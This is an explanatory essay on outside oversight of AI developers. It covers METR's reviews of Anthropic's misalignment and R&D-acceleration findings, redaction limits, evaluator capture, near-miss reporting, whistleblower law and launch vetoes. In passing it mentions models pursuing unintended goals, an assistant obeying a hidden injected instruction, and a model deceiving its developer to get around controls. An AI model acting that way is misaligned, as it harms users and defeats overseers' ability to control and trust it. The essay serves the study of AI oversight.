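METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a separate assessment of how fast the company's research was speeding up. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked under older terms than those Anthropic had just announced. They saw only the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review.

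Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

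Anthropic did not use its veto and redacted nothing. The veto could still have affected the review, since reviewers who know about a veto may soften their language in advance. But the review is harsh enough that they can't have softened it very much.

For the November assessment, METR had far more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens (computing time on Anthropic's models), mostly to analyze data. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

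Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

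According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR did have the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Apollo negotiated a similar right at OpenAI to explain publicly the limits of its work. Without such disclosures, readers could mistake a gap in the evidence for a lack of problems.

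#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November work also revealed how Anthropic had described the acceleration in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

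METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was literally true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because a doubling is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had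 met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

#### What a reader can check

Readers can compare the published scores of Anthropic's released models and see how much the answer depends on METR's choices. Different analyses of the benchmark data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The redacted internal data, what the researchers told METR, and how METR got from all this to 80% are impossible for readers to check.

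The House of Commons business committee also failed to get the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused its request in a letter of December 4. White accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Readers currently have to decide how far to trust METR, but companies could reduce this problem without helping their competitors much. They could show the same evidence to a second team that writes its conclusions before seeing METR's, or promise to publish redacted data after a year, when newer models will have made most of it obsolete.

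SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still depends on their permission for access.

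The October review and the August wording are evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but they don't show whether METR would still do so if it expected to lose its access as a result.

### When outsiders settle in

Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, government inspectors who work inside large banks. Their record is mixed.

In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had failed to act before the financial crisis. Staff told Beim that examiners deferred to the banks and to their own bosses. One reported seeing "capture" within three weeks, meaning that a regulator had come to share the interests of those it regulates.

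In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates Wells Fargo, reviewed how it had missed a scandal in which the bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It found that its examiners had known in early 2010 about some 700 internal complaints involving sales practices, and had asked a senior executive about them but did not properly follow up. The examiners had excellent access, but they apparently failed to see the complaints as a sign of a larger problem, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings.

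In a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the same factory before. This suggests that familiarity itself makes inspectors less critical. The factories may have improved between audits, but the pattern is still a good reason to send someone new.

But distance can also weaken oversight. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after the Comptroller's office closed local branches, the banks those branches had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. So the better remedy is probably to keep evaluators inside and replace some of them regularly. Newcomers could write down what looks odd in their first week, before colleagues explain why it is normal.

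Who pays the inspector also matters. In Gujarat, India, factories traditionally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in which a central fund paid some auditors instead, assigned them to factories at random and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

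The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Pay | Control over publication | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | None, apart from free tokens | Anthropic can redact | None |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No equity in Anthropic | Anthropic can redact set categories | None |
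| OpenAI's assessors | An agreed scope | Must disclose conflicts of interest | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None |
| Resident bank examiners | Broad, by law | Government salary | Findings mostly secret | Their agency can order a bank to stop a practice |

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates METR's power over the company. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can force it to change. But METR can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, which an examiner normally can't do.

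### Reporting near misses

Six evaluators can't watch everything, so they depend on employees to tell them about problems. Aviation has a well-tested way to get people to report their own mistakes.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

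The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the job. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Analysts read each report, sometimes phone the reporter, and then remove identifying details before adding it to a database. They also alert people who can fix urgent hazards.

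The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the person has had no other in the past five years.

The reports cannot show how often something happens. If reports of a mistake rise from 100 to 200 in a year, the mistake may have become twice as common, or the share of people reporting it may have risen from 10% to 20%. NASA also doesn't verify most reports, and pilots have a stronger motive to report mistakes that could get them punished. Like the interviews with nurses, the reports are most useful for finding hazards to investigate.

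AI companies also have near misses, such as when an assistant obeys a hidden instruction and a filter happens to stop the outgoing email. But the aviation system would need some changes to work for AI. An AI engineer has no license to lose and is more likely to fear her employer, so she needs protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality. Anonymity is also harder to preserve because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a detailed account of a model's failure may identify both the company and the team.

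### Schemes for AI incidents and flaws

Existing schemes for AI mostly collect incidents from companies or the news, not confessions from individuals.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A nonprofit's editors | Leans toward cases that reached the news |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organizations, voluntarily | MITRE, which shares anonymized reports | Depends on companies' willingness |
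| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, and the public | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Covers only critical incidents |
| EU AI Act, rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | Their developers | The European Commission's AI Office | Covers only serious incidents |

California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most near misses fall outside the legal definitions because nobody was hurt. SB 53 makes a useful exception by covering cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

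A flaw is a weakness that may not have harmed anyone yet. In computer security, the person who finds one typically tells the software's maker privately and publishes after an agreed time. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a similar system for AI, with a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith testers, and a center that passes reports to every developer affected. The center matters because a prompt that breaks one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too.

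### Staff who warn the public

When internal channels fail, an employee may go to a regulator or the press. Under SB 53, a large AI developer may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported.

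The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. It probably doesn't cover a customer's engineer who sees an agent misbehave. It is also unclear whether a sense that "something feels off" amounts to reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger. An employee with tacit knowledge may therefore have to turn it into a testable claim before the law protects her, and may need colleagues' help to do so.

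Other laws protect reports of illegal conduct. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected violations of the law, and since August 2026 EU whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. But a company can take a serious risk without breaking any law.

Financial pressure can keep people silent even where the law protects them. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

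In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month also reported the personal views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Both men thought AI was dangerous, and they disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic was behaving responsibly.

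By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Robinson was unusually well placed to know how OpenAI writes its reports, but outsiders can't test descriptions as vague as "broken" or "strengthening controls". A claim that a manager removed a particular test result would be much easier to check, and an embedded evaluator could check it without publishing the result. People who resign also lose their access, so their knowledge of the company soon becomes outdated.

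### Letting a concern block a launch

When an employee or outside evaluator raises a concern that nobody can quantify, someone has to decide whether it should stop a launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative evidence block a launch. Anthropic has moved toward more flexibility. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that critics object to a version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary.

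The best argument for blocking a launch over an unquantified worry is that a rule requiring numbers gives more weight to familiar dangers, which people have had time to measure. The Thiokol engineers couldn't quantify their worry about the cold before Challenger's last flight, but they were right. A delay is also usually easier to undo than a launch, especially if the company releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which it can't take back.

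The main argument against is that a veto for everyone would stop almost everything. Suppose that 20 testers each object to 5% of good models, and that they do so independently. The chance that at least one of them objects to a good model is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A company that gave each tester a permanent veto would block nearly two-thirds of its good launches. Testers could also use vetoes to win unrelated arguments, and nobody can answer an objection that has no stated reason. Managers might respond by choosing testers who never object.

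These arguments count against permanent vetoes much more than against short delays. If each objection triggers a two-day hold, and several objections share the same hold, the average good launch is delayed by 0.64 × 2, or about 1.3 days. During the hold, the tester has to help turn the concern into something others can test. If the tests find nothing, the launch goes ahead. If they are inconclusive, a named executive can approve the launch but has to give written reasons, with a copy to the embedded evaluators.

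NASA used something close to this in June 2006, three years after it lost Columbia. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained why. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July. One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, but the dissenters had objected openly, and everyone knew that he had accepted the risk.

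An AI company would have to apply such a rule before its own staff start using a model, because an agent with access to the company's code can do damage months before anyone schedules a public launch.
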